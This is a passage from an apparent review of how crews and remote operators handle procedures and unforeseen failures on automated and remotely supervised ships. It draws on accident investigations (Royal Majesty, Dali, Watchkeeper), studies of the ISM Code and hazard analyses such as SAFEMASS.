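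The company's ferries had sailed with bow or stern doors open at least five times before. Managers knew about some of these sailings but did not tell the captains of their other ferries. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* reported that Mr Justice Sheen, who led the formal investigation, found a "disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company's management. He also held the captain, the first officer and the assistant bosun partly responsible. The disaster helped bring about the ISM Code, and the inquiry led Britain to set up its Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), according to the MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*.

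Passive monitoring from shore, where an operator waits for alerts, relies on a similar assumption that a ship sending no alerts is safe. A centre that works this way needs some positive sign that nothing is wrong, such as a regular message confirming that the ship's sensors and alarms are working.

### *Royal Majesty*: more than 34 hours without noticing

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. Less than an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This estimate did not account for the wind and current that were slowly pushing the ship westwards. At 22:25 the next day, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt.

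The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). When the ship's GPS receiver lost the satellites, it chirped for one second and then displayed two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The receiver had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, because they expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank data or a position that stopped changing.

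The autopilot had its own loud alarm, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were almost identical, so the alarm did not sound. Earlier GPS problems had usually set it off, so the officers had probably come to rely on it.

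The company's written rules required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not specify how or require them to compare GPS with Loran-C, an older radio-based system on board that was apparently working throughout. The officers plotted a position on the paper chart every hour, as the master wanted, and an auditor who inspected the chart would have found good compliance. But the officers took these positions from the GPS receiver, so the plots matched the autopilot's map without providing an independent check.

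As the ship neared the coast, there were more and more signs that something was wrong:

- At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy. He couldn't confirm it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, but told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.
- From about 20:30 lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.
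- The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He explained later that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
- Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and again the second officer took no action.

A depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at the zero setting used in port.

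The NTSB attributed the accident to the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training, flaws in the design of the equipment and its operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. It called the fault a "silent" failure. Both manufacturers had foreseen that a GPS receiver might lose its signal, but neither had allowed for how the other's equipment would respond. Like the raft, the combination was therefore a failure that nobody foresaw and that raised no effective alarm.

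One written rule could still have prevented the grounding. The company required officers to call the master if they did not sight a navigation mark when they expected to, but the second officer broke this rule. Such a rule works whatever the cause, because it applies whenever an expected event does not happen and officers do not have to identify a particular fault first. The accident supports written rules of this kind, but it also shows how easily someone who trusts a display can explain away the event that should trigger the rule.

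A remote operator would have even fewer independent signs of a position error, because there would be no lookouts to report unexpected lights. Regularly comparing two position sources that share no inputs would catch many faults that nobody had listed. The NTSB wanted designers to build this comparison into the equipment, with an alarm. Automating the check would also remove the temptation to skip it.

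### *Dali*: four minutes from blackout to bridge

The container ship *Dali* was leaving Baltimore at night on 26 March 2024 when a loose signal wire disconnected inside a switchboard. This cut the low-voltage power that ran the ship's lights, its steering pumps and the pumps that cooled the main engine. The table lists the main events, with times from the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

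| Seconds after the blackout | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Low-voltage power fails and the steering pumps stop |
| 8 | The main engine shuts down automatically |
| 58 | The ship's electrician restores low-voltage power by hand |
| 59 | The senior pilot phones his dispatcher to have the bridge closed |
| 70 | The emergency generator connects, 25 seconds later than the rules allow |
| 122 | The senior pilot orders the crew to drop an anchor |
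| 124 | The generators lose fuel pressure and power fails again |
| 156 | The electrician restores low-voltage power again |
| 201 | Police stop traffic onto the bridge |
| 249 | The ship hits a bridge pier |

Much of the bridge collapsed, and six of the seven road workers on it died.

The NTSB found that the engineers had responded to the first blackout in good time. Many alarms went off at once and they had to work in near darkness, but they established that the high-voltage side still had power and closed the right breakers. They didn't need to know about the wire, which investigators later took a month to find, according to The Maritime Executive. People responding to a blackout may therefore do better to start by identifying what has stopped working rather than the cause.

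Rødseth and Wennersberg assume that an operator ashore will very likely need less than a minute to understand a situation. This can be checked against the *Dali*, where engineers and an electrician who were already in or near the control room took about 58 seconds to diagnose the fault and restore power. An operator who was looking at another ship might well take longer.

In the wheelhouse, the pilots and crew tried the rudder, an anchor and the bow thruster, and called for tugs. The tug that answered was 16 minutes away. The NTSB judged these actions timely too, but the ship had no propulsion and was too close to the bridge for them to work.

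Most of the useful decisions had to come earlier, and some would have suited a written procedure. The ship's operator, Synergy, let the crew choose whether certain breakers worked manually or automatically, and the crew had set them to manual. In automatic mode, a backup transformer would have restored power in about 10 seconds, giving the crew 48 more seconds with working steering pumps, or roughly a fifth of the time before impact. The engine would still have stopped, because its builder had configured it to shut down when cooling-water pressure fell. As on *Viking Sky*, automatic protection for the machinery left the ship without propulsion in an emergency.

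The crew's improvisation caused the second blackout. The ship's pumps for supplying the generators with pressurized fuel had backups and restarted automatically. For at least seven months, the crew had instead used a flushing pump, meant for cleaning pipes during maintenance. It had no backup, and after a blackout someone had to go down two decks to restart it. The crew thought the proper pumps and pipes contained fuel that broke emissions rules in some areas, and possibly bacteria, and that cleaning them would take several days. The flushing pump had also caused a blackout in port the day before.

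Synergy's safety management system did not mention the pump. The company's experts ashore were in touch with the ship at least daily and could see live machinery data, and its inspections lasted a week or more, yet its managers did not know what the crew was doing. This is the gap between written procedures and practice that Dekker wanted companies to investigate. Remote centres face the same risk, because a supervisor can have plenty of data about a ship and still not know how people have set it up.

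The *Dali* accident falls into more than one of the four categories. A blackout is a foreseen failure with an alarm. The generators' dependence on a pump that would not restart was a combination the company had not foreseen. The loose wire triggered no alarm until it disconnected, though an inspection with an infrared camera might have found it. On an uncrewed ship, the pump would have been the worst of these problems, because nobody could have gone down to restart it.

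A dispatcher ashore may have saved lives by departing from procedure. The pilots' association required him to contact the US Coast Guard in an emergency. While looking up the number, he saw the bridge authority's number and called that first, as he had learned to do in earlier training. Police were already at the bridge because of the roadworks, and they stopped traffic 48 seconds before the impact. The association then changed its protocol to match his actions. Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB describes the episode as a successful use of the association's procedure, which shows how easily a successful departure can be recorded as compliance.

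### Watchkeeper: overriding automation that was right

Remote ship operators, like the crews of uncrewed aircraft, rely on screens and sensors to control a distant vehicle. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues therefore analysed the crash of a Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance aircraft, at West Wales Airport on 13 June 2018.

The aircraft was landing automatically in a crosswind. Its landing system did not detect contact with the ground in the time allowed, so it aborted the landing and began to climb for another attempt, as designed. Meanwhile the aircraft had drifted off the runway, and the crew in the ground control station saw grass on the video feed and believed it had landed there. One pilot tried to abort the landing, not realising the system had already done so, and two seconds later cut the engine. The aircraft fell from 40 feet and glided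 across a road into a tree. The crew had about six seconds to deal with the emergency.

Lynch and colleagues used the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed in 1976, to explain why cutting the engine made sense to the pilot. In this model, information from the world activates a schema, a mental template built from experience. The schema directs what a person does and looks for next, and the resulting information may then strengthen or change the schema. The researchers worked with four specialists to sort the events in the official accident report into world, schema and action. They then drew one cycle for what happened and another for what should have happened.

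In the cycle for what happened, each piece of information fitted the idea that the aircraft had landed. The aircraft had also drifted on earlier landings at the airport, so the drift did not seem alarming. Air traffic control reported a touchdown. The video then showed grass that looked stationary. The crew knew from trials that the aircraft slowed much faster on grass, so they thought they had to cut the engine quickly. In the cycle for what should have happened, the pilots look at the landing display for the words "ground contact" and "free roll", see an abort message instead, and leave the engine running.

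The pilot's decision would have been reasonable if the aircraft had been on the grass. Rasmussen's scheme would class this as a rule-based error, because the pilot misclassified the situation. Before the emergency, the pilot had been reading each landing stage aloud from the display. A rule to read the current stage before cutting the engine might have prevented the error, though six seconds left little time to do so. The abort message was also easy to miss, while the video was compelling. The camera was meant for reconnaissance, and the crew had turned it to face backwards to protect it during landing.

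The immediate override that the MASS Code recommends is sensible when the automation is wrong, but at West Wales the automation was right, and cutting the engine left no time to correct the mistake. Designers could make the system require confirmation before any action that the operator can't reverse, though this would cause some delay in a real emergency.

An alert did appear, but the crew had not been prepared for this combination of events, so the accident belongs in the same category as the thruster fault. The simulators covered about 71 emergencies, while the aircraft had 760 possible failures and alerts. Training for all 760 would still not have covered combinations, and there are 288,420 possible pairs. Most pairs would be harmless or impossible, but no company could write or rehearse a procedure for each. The simulator could not reproduce a landing in which the system failed to detect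 the ground while the video showed the aircraft leaving the runway.

Five people were in the control station that day instead of the usual three. The spare pilot said "engine cut", and the two pilots could not tell who had spoken. Remote operations centres that plan to bring in extra staff during an emergency will need to make clear who gives orders.

Lynch and colleagues point out that ships are slower than aircraft, so their operators usually have more time. This makes the six-second emergency an imperfect model for a ship. But even with more time, operators can keep a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing, as the officers of *Royal Majesty* did for well over a day.

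### What investigators don't get to see

Dekker's objection to studying only accidents also applies to investigators' reports, because these can't show how often procedures or judgement succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators follow a procedure for 900 faults and mishandle 2% of them, and use judgement for another 100 and mishandle 10%. If every mishandled fault causes an accident, 18 accidents will involve procedures and 10 will involve judgement. Someone who read only the accident reports would find procedures involved in almost two-thirds of the cases, even though operators mishandled faults a fifth as often when they followed a procedure as when they used judgement.

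Cases in which someone prevented an accident are hard to find. If an officer on another cruise ship had compared GPS with Loran-C, found a loose cable and reconnected it, there would probably have been no investigation. Unsafe practices that happen to cause no harm go unrecorded too. Each time one of the Zeebrugge ferry's sister ships sailed safely with its doors open, the crew could have concluded that the system worked. Five such sailings came to light, but nobody knows how many others there were.

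Hindsight also affects how investigators judge the people involved. Anyone who knows where *Royal Majesty* ran aground will see the red lights as an obvious warning, but the second officer saw them alongside a detailed map that showed the ship on course. The NTSB made some allowance for this. It considered it reasonable that he had not responded when fishing crews radioed a cruise ship almost two hours before the grounding, because they gave a position about 17 miles from where he thought he was. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight may have influenced their own analysis, which also depended on how complete the official report was.

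Even thorough investigators may have little evidence of how people reached their decisions. The *Dali*'s voyage data recorder stopped recording speed, steering and other ship data during the first blackout. It also mixed several microphones into shared channels and did not capture the engine room's side of telephone calls, so the available record is weakest on how the engineers diagnosed the fault. Much of the account of who saw what on *Royal Majesty* comes from the officers' testimony, and one of them had misled the master. A remote operations centre could fill some of these gaps by recording every screen and conversation, but the recordings wouldn't capture an operator's unspoken reasons for ignoring a reading.

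Recommendations can make written rules look more effective than the evidence shows. After the *Dali* accident, the NTSB recommended that Synergy write procedures for the fuel pumps and the breakers. Both are sensible, and they cover two problems that had come as surprises. But once investigators know what went wrong, they can nearly always identify a rule that would have helped. Researchers have to watch people at work or give them faults to solve to find out whether a company's existing rules and training would help operators handle the next unfamiliar fault.

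## How crews and remote operators use procedures in practice

Researchers have sailed with conventional crews and asked them what they do with the written procedures that the ISM Code requires. Most of these seafarers thought that experience kept them safe and that the paperwork did little, although there is some evidence that the code has made ships safer. Researchers have studied the use of procedures much less in remote operations centres, which are still new.

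### Seamanship and paperwork

Seafarers call good judgement seamanship. *One size fits all?* (Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik, 2017) quotes researcher Fabienne Knudsen's 2009 description of its ideals as a blend of professional knowledge, professional pride and common sense based on experience. She reported that many seafarers felt written procedures worked against all of these.

*SØMANDSKAB*, an article on safety rules and work identity among Danish seafarers, makes the same argument and connects it to a theory of how people acquire skills. Novices follow rules regardless of context, while experts respond to the particular situation, often by intuition. A detailed checklist therefore makes an experienced officer work like a beginner. The theory fits everyday ship handling well but rare faults less well, because few officers have had enough practice with such faults to become experts in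 Kahneman and Klein's sense.

Seamanship also has to do with status. *Production and protection* attributes good seamanship to people who keep the ship safe by their own professional judgement, without waiting for instructions. Someone who takes pride in this may dislike a useful checklist as much as a useless one, so complaints about paperwork aren't always evidence that the paperwork is bad. After fieldwork on eight ships, Vandeskog (2015) reported in *The Legitimacy of Safety Management Systems in the Minds of Norwegian Seafarers* that most of the seafarers had a negative view of their safety management systems, but had no doubt that procedures had reduced accidents in many fields.

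For *Re-boxing seamanship* (2020), Kongsvik, Haavik and colleagues interviewed 15 seafarers on two offshore service vessels and observed them at work. The seafarers thought that new technology, a growing number of procedures and changes in training were pushing their professional competence aside. "It's almost like you're not allowed to think for yourself anymore," one told the researchers, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *New technology may weaken seafarers' professional judgment*. Haavik accepts that following procedures and monitoring the technology is usually good enough. He worries that seafarers who rarely use their judgement may be unprepared when bad weather, other vessels or technical problems create a situation that no procedure covers.

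The study documents this worry through fifteen interviews, which can't show that skills have declined, and it leaves the net effect open. It describes how knowledge that individual seafarers used to hold is increasingly spread across technology, procedures and regulations. This goes further in a remote operations centre, because operators there depend on other people's sensors, software and documents for almost everything they know about a ship.

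### One safety system, two opinions of it

*The effectiveness of the ISM Code* (Bhattacharya, 2012) gives the most detailed account of how managers and crews see the same procedures. Bhattacharya interviewed 20 managers at two tanker companies, then spent 49 days on four of the companies' ships, interviewing 67 seafarers and keeping a diary of what they did.

The managers thought their systems were sound and blamed accidents on crews who didn't follow them. They insisted on standard procedures because they couldn't see what happened on board, and because the crews changed every few months and new arrivals often knew little about the ship.

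All the seafarers dismissed the system. Officers called the checklists reminders at best, and mostly filled them in out of habit. One chief officer complained that the tank-cleaning procedure listed checks that everyone knew, but "does not say anything about how to fix a problem". An operator facing an unanticipated failure lacks the same guidance.

On one ship, the engineers preferred their own manual. It contained diagrams of the machinery and pipes, step-by-step instructions, and notes on hazards and surprises that engineers had met in earlier jobs. They had used it since before the current managers took over the ship, and they kept it up to date. So these engineers were willing to follow written procedures if the procedures described their ship and came from people who did the work. A manual like this can gradually cover failures that its first writers did not foresee, but only after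 somebody has dealt with each one without its help.

The companies had less chance to learn in this way because crews kept problems to themselves. Officers reported an incident only if it had caused damage or injury, because they expected the office to blame them. Both companies officially had a no-blame policy, but their forms listed failure to follow rules and lack of ability among the possible causes. Ratings, the sailors below officer rank, stayed quiet in safety meetings because they feared a bad remark in an appraisal could prevent them from getting another contract.

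Bhattacharya concludes that the code had effectively failed, because seafarers had no real part in managing risk. Participation is only one measure, though, and port inspectors detained the two companies' ships much less often than the industry average. Managers credited the system for this, while seafarers credited their own skill, and interviews can't establish who was right.

### Evidence in the code's favour

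A Greek study summarised by Bhattacharya comes closer to measuring the code's effect. It covered 268 ship accidents from before and after the code came into force. The share caused by human error fell from about 64% to 52%, and among tankers and roll-on roll-off passenger ships from about 84% to 55%. This is encouraging, but the share could also have fallen because other causes became more common. Oil companies' own inspections of tankers may also explain some of the fall.

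The broadest recent review is IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), by four experts IMO commissioned. They report that the world fleet lost about 200 ships a year three decades ago and 26 in 2023. Reported serious casualties, such as collisions and machinery failures, rose by 6% between 2014 and 2023. Neither trend shows the effect of the International Safety Management Code alone, because ships, navigation equipment and the size of the fleet also changed.

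The experts also interviewed 30 people from regulators, shipping companies, seafarers' organisations and other bodies. Most of these groups thought that the code had raised safety standards and made companies accountable for what happened on their ships, and some mentioned better communication between ship and shore. In an earlier Finnish study that the experts cite, most seafarers and company staff also emphasised the benefits but complained about bureaucracy. *Analysis of the implementation of the International Safety Management Code*, which examined seafarers' views, reports that officers and crew now communicate more openly and work more as a team.

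The negative figures in the IMO's review need care because they come from selective samples. Of the 1,501 seafarers who took its survey, 273 answered a question about which parts of the code needed improvement, and 27.5% of those complained of too much paperwork. But seafarers with nothing to criticise could skip the question. The experts also found that 94% of 65 accident reports described a safety management system that was incomplete or that the company had not fully put into practice. But they had searched for reports that mentioned safety management, so this proportion is weak evidence about accidents in general. Only 17% of the reports identified a lack of written procedures, which suggests that most of these companies had documents but did not use them well.

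Seafarers who speak scornfully of procedures may still use them. In a survey for *Procedure Negligence in Coastal Cargo*, 69% of respondents disagreed with the statement that they never used written procedures in their work on board. Only 11% agreed that competition between companies sometimes forced them to violate safety procedures. Respondents may have under-reported their own violations, but their answers suggest that most of them use written procedures at least sometimes.

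### Fewer injuries but more ship accidents

A study of Norwegian passenger shipping offers a possible explanation for the mixed evidence. After 2000, injuries to people on board fell considerably, while ship accidents such as groundings and collisions with quays increased. Størkersen and colleagues interviewed 47 people to find out whether safety management might have contributed to both trends. Nineteen worked for the maritime and coastal authorities, 12 worked in the offices of companies that ran high-speed passenger craft, and 16 were crew.

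The crews generally liked procedures that made everyday work easier and safer, such as those for maintenance, rest periods, protective equipment and emergency training. One man with 17 years in his job recalled getting no emergency training when he was young. These procedures can prevent crushed fingers and falls, and they rarely conflict with seamanship.

Navigators had more trouble. The system required them to concentrate fully on navigation, and they agreed with this, but they also had to answer calls from customers and the office, reply to emails, fill in logs and find replacements for colleagues who were ill, often while steering the ship. Some of the interruptions came from the safety paperwork. One company's system also prescribed a course for each route that did not account for current or weather, so experienced navigators broke the rules whenever they adjusted the course to suit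 the conditions.

Størkersen and colleagues conclude that safety management probably helps to prevent personal injuries, while extensive procedures can hinder navigation. This explanation is plausible, but it is their own inference, as they did not ask interviewees to compare the two kinds of accident. Norway had applied the code to passenger ships since 1995, and their main accident figures start in 2000, so those figures cannot be used to compare accidents before and after the code. Commercial pressure is a strong alternative explanation. Norwegian counties usually had to award routes to the cheapest bidder, and most fined companies for late departures or arrivals, which gave companies reasons to cut crews and tighten schedules whatever the safety system required.

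The finding is still useful for deciding where to use detailed procedures. They seem to work best for tasks that people can prepare for and complete without interruption, such as testing a standby steering pump before departure. Avoiding traffic with one steering pump out of action does not meet those conditions, and an operator who has to fill in a form at the same time may do it worse.

### Why procedures multiply

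The ISM Code is short and leaves companies free to write simple procedures, yet many have thick manuals. In her doctoral thesis, Størkersen attributes much of this to auditing. Companies need systems that an auditor can easily check, which can make the procedures more complicated. She argues that the code's provisions on documentation and verification now outweigh its core provisions on safety.

Evidence from the tanker companies supports her. A safety manager who audited his own company's ships told Bhattacharya that checking documentation "is in fact the only thing I do". Officers on all four ships spent several hours a week on forms and checklists, sometimes during their watches. They completed some forms long after the event and falsified others. One second officer on watch was filling in planning forms for a passage the ship had already finished.

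Companies also add to their procedures after each incident. One company representative told IMO's experts that, after a near miss, people ashore have to show what they have added to the safety system or the checklist. Hardly anyone has a comparable reason to remove an item. Some Norwegian regulators use audits to point out parts a company could drop, but their formal task is to verify that a system exists and that people follow it, regardless of its quality.

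Shipping companies could avoid some of this by letting the people who use the procedures help write them, as the IMO's experts recommend. The experts also want companies to make procedures specific to the ship and test how usable they are. Interviewees in the coastal cargo study said they followed procedures more often when these were useful and timely.

### A rescue with and without a shore operator

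Researchers have far less often observed people following procedures with support from a remote operator. The closest example comes from *MF Estelle*, an automated ferry that carries up to 24 passengers on a canal in Stockholm. The ferry crosses and docks by itself while one operator supervises from on board. Bram, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios*, asked three mariners to practise rescuing someone from the water, using a floating life vest as the casualty.

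Two drills followed the current arrangement, with one operator on board and a safety officer available by phone. In a third drill, a second mariner acted as the remote operator. The ferry had no control centre, so this person sat on its bridge with the view outside blocked and steered using cameras, a chart and data from laser sensors.

| Task | One operator on board | With a simulated remote operator |
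|---|---|---|
| Keep the casualty in sight | A "passenger" points | The person on deck watches while preparing equipment |
| Steer the ferry | The operator goes back and forth between bridge and deck | The remote operator steers, with directions by phone |
| Prepare the rescue sling | Starts when the ferry is close | Starts once the two are in contact |

The operator working alone had the most difficulty approaching the casualty. The life vest drifted away while the operator walked from the bridge to the deck, so retrieving it took several attempts. With someone else steering, the person on deck could stay at the rescue gate. But the remote operator could barely find the vest on the cameras. The laser sensors were working but did not detect it, as had happened with the raft at dusk, although the mariners said these sensors could pick up birds and canoeists. The mariners thought a real person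 would have been easier to see.

They also departed from the written procedure, with mixed results. It called for clips to hold the sling to a pole, but previous experience had shown that a properly clipped sling was almost impossible to release, so they fastened it loosely with only a few clips. In one of the drills without a remote operator, the operator forgot to press an emergency stop that the procedure required, and the automatic positioning system restarted the thrusters and pushed the casualty away. A rule that simply demanded compliance would have treated this slip the same as the sensible adaptation to bad equipment.

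A colleague ashore might have caught the slip. The mariners on deck described each action over the phone without being told to. They said afterwards that this helped them follow the right steps and let the listener point out any they had missed. A remote centre could easily adopt the habit, but it depends on the connection, and during one drill the operator's phone fell out of a pocket into the canal.

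The study had three participants and only one drill with a remote operator, so it can't show that shore support makes rescues faster or safer. Bram and colleagues acknowledge that the test also favoured the remote arrangement, because the operator was on the ferry's own bridge and could feel its movement and the vibration of the thrusters. The drills are better evidence about the procedure itself, since even a few attempts in daylight and fairly calm weather exposed steps that didn't work as written.

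### What ferry crews and control centres report

*Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) covers more people and more of the work. Man and Persson, who work for the technology company ABB, visited ferries, control centres and related workplaces, mainly in the Nordic countries. They drew on 44 professionals, 27 with a background in navigation and 17 in engineering or other technical work.

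Engineers on board described noticing faults by unusual sounds or smells before any alarm went off, and Jung and colleagues' interviewees had said much the same. Operators ashore would depend more on the alarms, which may not be reliable. On one hybrid ferry, the engineers estimated that almost half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. A centre that wrote a procedure for each alarm would spend much of its time responding to faults that didn't exist, and its operators would soon doubt the alarms.

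On another ferry, engineers said that a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. Remote operators could not realistically match each alarm to its own checklist, so a written procedure might have them start by finding out which parts of the electrical system still have power, as the engineers on the *Dali* did.

The control centres have their own problems. One had up to 13 screens at each desk, with systems that worked in different ways. Another moved the rest of the fleet to a backup operator whenever the main operator was busy with a critical event, which participants thought might work less well with more ships. Experienced mariners also worried that operators would carry assumptions from one vessel to another, such as the state of its battery. An operator who did this could follow a procedure that was correct for a different ship.

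It was also unclear when a captain should defer to the centre. One company planned to move responsibility ashore in phases but had largely not defined how control would pass between ship and shore in each phase. Some navigators wanted people on board to keep control of manoeuvring for now, while some engineers ashore wanted the centre to have control from the start. If the company hasn't decided who should act, a fault-response procedure can't specify it, and operators might hesitate or give conflicting orders.

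The study is valuable because it includes engineers, whom earlier research on remote operation had largely ignored. But much of it concerns what people expect to go wrong in future centres. Man and Persson do not measure how often operators consult procedures or depart from them, or what happens when they depart.

### Who should sit at the desk

Operators' backgrounds matter a good deal if they have to depart from procedures. In *Identifying essential skills and competencies towards building a training framework*, Emad and Ghosh (2023) interviewed 37 people in six countries, including seafarers, trainers, regulators and shipbuilders. Both the seafarers and the trainers argued strongly for operators with seafaring backgrounds. One master mariner wanted operators to hold at least a master's licence, because they would need to know when to take over from the automation. This argument concerns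 takeovers, where no alarm prompts the operator to act.

As well as seafaring experience, the interviewees wanted operators to understand electronics, satellite communication, artificial intelligence and fault-finding, and to communicate well through a remote link. An engineer with 12 years at sea said that marine engineers were already skilled with mechanical and electrical failures but needed to know more about electronics. Knowledge of electronics would help with the thruster that disables the position sensors, because ship-handling experience might not reveal the connection between the two.

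*Technology and training* (2022), which combines specialist interviews with a questionnaire for deck officers, also concludes that remote operators will need seafaring experience. The officers were divided over whether the technology was an opportunity or a threat, and many feared for their jobs. Seafarers stand to gain if work ashore requires their qualifications, as do trainers who would teach the courses. They may well be right that operators need time at sea, but neither study compared the performance of operators with and without it.

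Operating companies describe their work in much the same way. OMS in Singapore says the pilots at its centre are certified master mariners. Haagensen, writing as an Ocean Infinity executive, says that experience at sea still matters but that people increasingly apply it from shore, through supervision and planning. He also sees an advantage in being able to bring specialists and "procedure owners" into an operation when needed. An operator whose checklist doesn't fit the situation could then ask the person responsible for it, which a ship's officer can seldom do in the middle of a fault. Both companies are promoting their services, and neither gives figures on how often operators call for such help or how quickly it arrives.

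### What carries over to a control room

Remote operators probably need ship-specific procedures even more than crews do, because a crew works on one ship at a time, while a remote operator may switch between several and confuse them. Software could open the right manual for whichever ship the operator selects. But remote operators can't compare diagrams with the actual pipes, as the tanker engineers could. Unless someone visits the ship, a mistake in the manual or an unrecorded change, like the *Dali* crew's use of a flushing pump, could go unnoticed until the operator needs the procedure.

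Remote operation could reduce paperwork, because computers can log much of what officers now write by hand, and managers in the same building as the operators have less need of forms to find out what happened. It could also add paperwork, because working so close together makes it easier to monitor operators and blame them. Størkersen and colleagues suggested moving navigators' administrative work ashore to let them concentrate. Navigators in a remote centre are already ashore, so a company would have to give this work to somebody else.

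Trust between staff and managers may also differ ashore. Bhattacharya traced much of the silence on the tankers to insecure, short-term contracts and a lack of trust between crews and managers. A permanent team at a remote centre might speak up more readily about a bad checklist, but none of these studies tested this. A small team that supervises many ships could also be too busy to revise its procedures.

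Many of the complaints about procedures come from Norway, Denmark and Sweden, and the best evidence on ferry control centres is also mainly Nordic. This may make procedures look less popular than they are elsewhere. Bhattacharya reports that in Anderson's survey, seafarers from wealthy countries such as the United Kingdom were more dismissive of the ISM Code than those from India and the Philippines. Emad and Ghosh's sample has a different bias, because all their seafarers and trainers came from Australia.

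The most worrying finding for silent failures is that officers filled in forms for checks long after the checks were due. A scheduled check may be the only way to find a worn engine part. A centre could make the operator enter the actual vibration readings instead of ticking a box, but recorded figures can still come from a faulty source, as the hourly positions on *Royal Majesty*'s chart did.

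## Hazard analyses of remotely supervised ships

Hazard analysis is an organised way of identifying possible failures before a ship sails, and it is part of the risk assessment expected under the MASS Code. Designers use the results to decide which faults should raise an alarm, which should trigger a fallback state and which the operator will have to handle.

### Three ways to look for failures

In a hazard workshop, people with different expertise go through a system one function at a time. They pair each function with guidewords such as "omitted", "too late" or "wrong object" to identify possible deviations, then ask what could cause each one, what it would lead to and what might prevent it. For a ship with two steering pumps, they would pair "start the standby pump" with "too late" and ask how far the ship might drift before the pump starts. They record the answers in a log, with one hazard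 per row.

A fault tree works backwards from a single accident. Analysts put the accident at the top, ask what could directly cause it, and repeat the question for each cause until they have enough detail. They join causes with an "or" gate if any one of them is enough, and with an "and" gate if all of them have to occur. For example, a ship loses its steering if the rudder jams or if both pumps fail, so the two pump failures go under an "and" gate.

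Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control, so it can find dangers in which no part breaks. Neurohr and colleagues describe four steps, which can be applied to the thruster that knocks out the position sensors:

1. Define the losses to avoid, such as a grounding.
2. Draw who or what controls what, and the feedback each controller receives. Here a computer commands the thrusters and gets the ship's position from the sensors.
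3. Ask when each command would be dangerous. Starting a thruster is dangerous if it interrupts the position data that the computer needs.
4. Work out how that could happen, for example through a drop in voltage.

Someone drawing a fault tree for "position lost" would have to think of the thruster as a possible cause. STPA makes this easier because analysts have to ask about every command, including "start thruster". They could still miss the fault if they leave the power supply out of their diagram.

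### Three ships and two operators

DNV GL, now DNV, combined a workshop with a fault tree in SAFEMASS, a project for EMSA. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) describes three hypothetical, identical 80-metre container ships crossing between Gothenburg in Sweden and Frederikshavn in Denmark. The crossing takes about five hours through busy waters. Nobody is on board, and one bridge operator and one engine operator supervise all three ships from Gothenburg.

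The ships navigate by themselves, but the bridge operator can override them at any time. Øie and colleagues assumed that the ships can't always detect a decline in their own performance, and that they carry on as before when they miss one. The concept therefore included these silent failures from the start. The study helps identify the consequences of such failures, but it can't show how common they would be.

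Eight people took part in the two-day workshop in October 2019. Five worked for DNV GL, and the others came from EMSA, the Norwegian Maritime Authority and the ship manager Wilhelmsen. DNV GL's staff had filled in part of the log beforehand. The group discussed situations such as a sailing regatta, kayaks that the software can't distinguish from floating timber, and a fishing crew using a dialect the system doesn't understand to say that they are about to turn round.

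The finished log has 50 rows. Some hazards are mundane, such as a fire drill that empties the control room or coffee spilled on the equipment. Others would be hard to spot from a technical drawing. For example, an operator under stress might give the right command to the wrong ship, or forget to switch a ship back to automatic after steering it by hand. An operator tired of alarms might change the settings and not tell the next shift, which seems quite likely on a ship with as many false alarms as the hybrid ferry Man and Persson described.

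### How a ship and its operator miss the same object

Øie and colleagues used 45 of the rows to build a fault tree for one accident, a failure to avoid a collision. It has five main branches: the ship fails to detect an object, misjudges the situation, plans the wrong manoeuvre or fails to carry it out, or the centre can no longer supervise. The detection branch, with the low raft at dusk as the object, looks like this:

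- **The ship's system misses the raft.**
  - All four detection systems have stopped working, because of a power, hardware or software failure. These are radar, cameras, lidar (which measures distances with a laser) and AIS (which receives the positions that other vessels broadcast).
  - Or all four are working but none detects the raft, because of poor visibility or limits in the software.
- **The bridge operator misses it too.**
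  - The operator doesn't realise that the system has missed something. The system may not have diagnosed its own failure, or the operator may be asleep, out of the room or overwhelmed by other alarms.
  - Or the operator knows that detection has failed but can't find the raft. There may be salt on the camera lens, or another ship may need attention.

Of the four detection systems, AIS cannot detect a raft, which broadcasts nothing, and the other three may fail together, since Øie and colleagues list poor visibility as a cause of failure for each. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three misses one raft in ten. If the misses were independent, all three would miss the same raft once in 1,000 encounters (0.1³). Now suppose that visibility is poor in a tenth of encounters, and that each system misses 55% of rafts then and 5% the rest of the time. Each still misses one in ten overall,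 but the chance that all three miss the same raft is 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about one in 60.

Øie and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the events in their tree because they had no valid data for most of them and did not think experts' estimates would be reliable.

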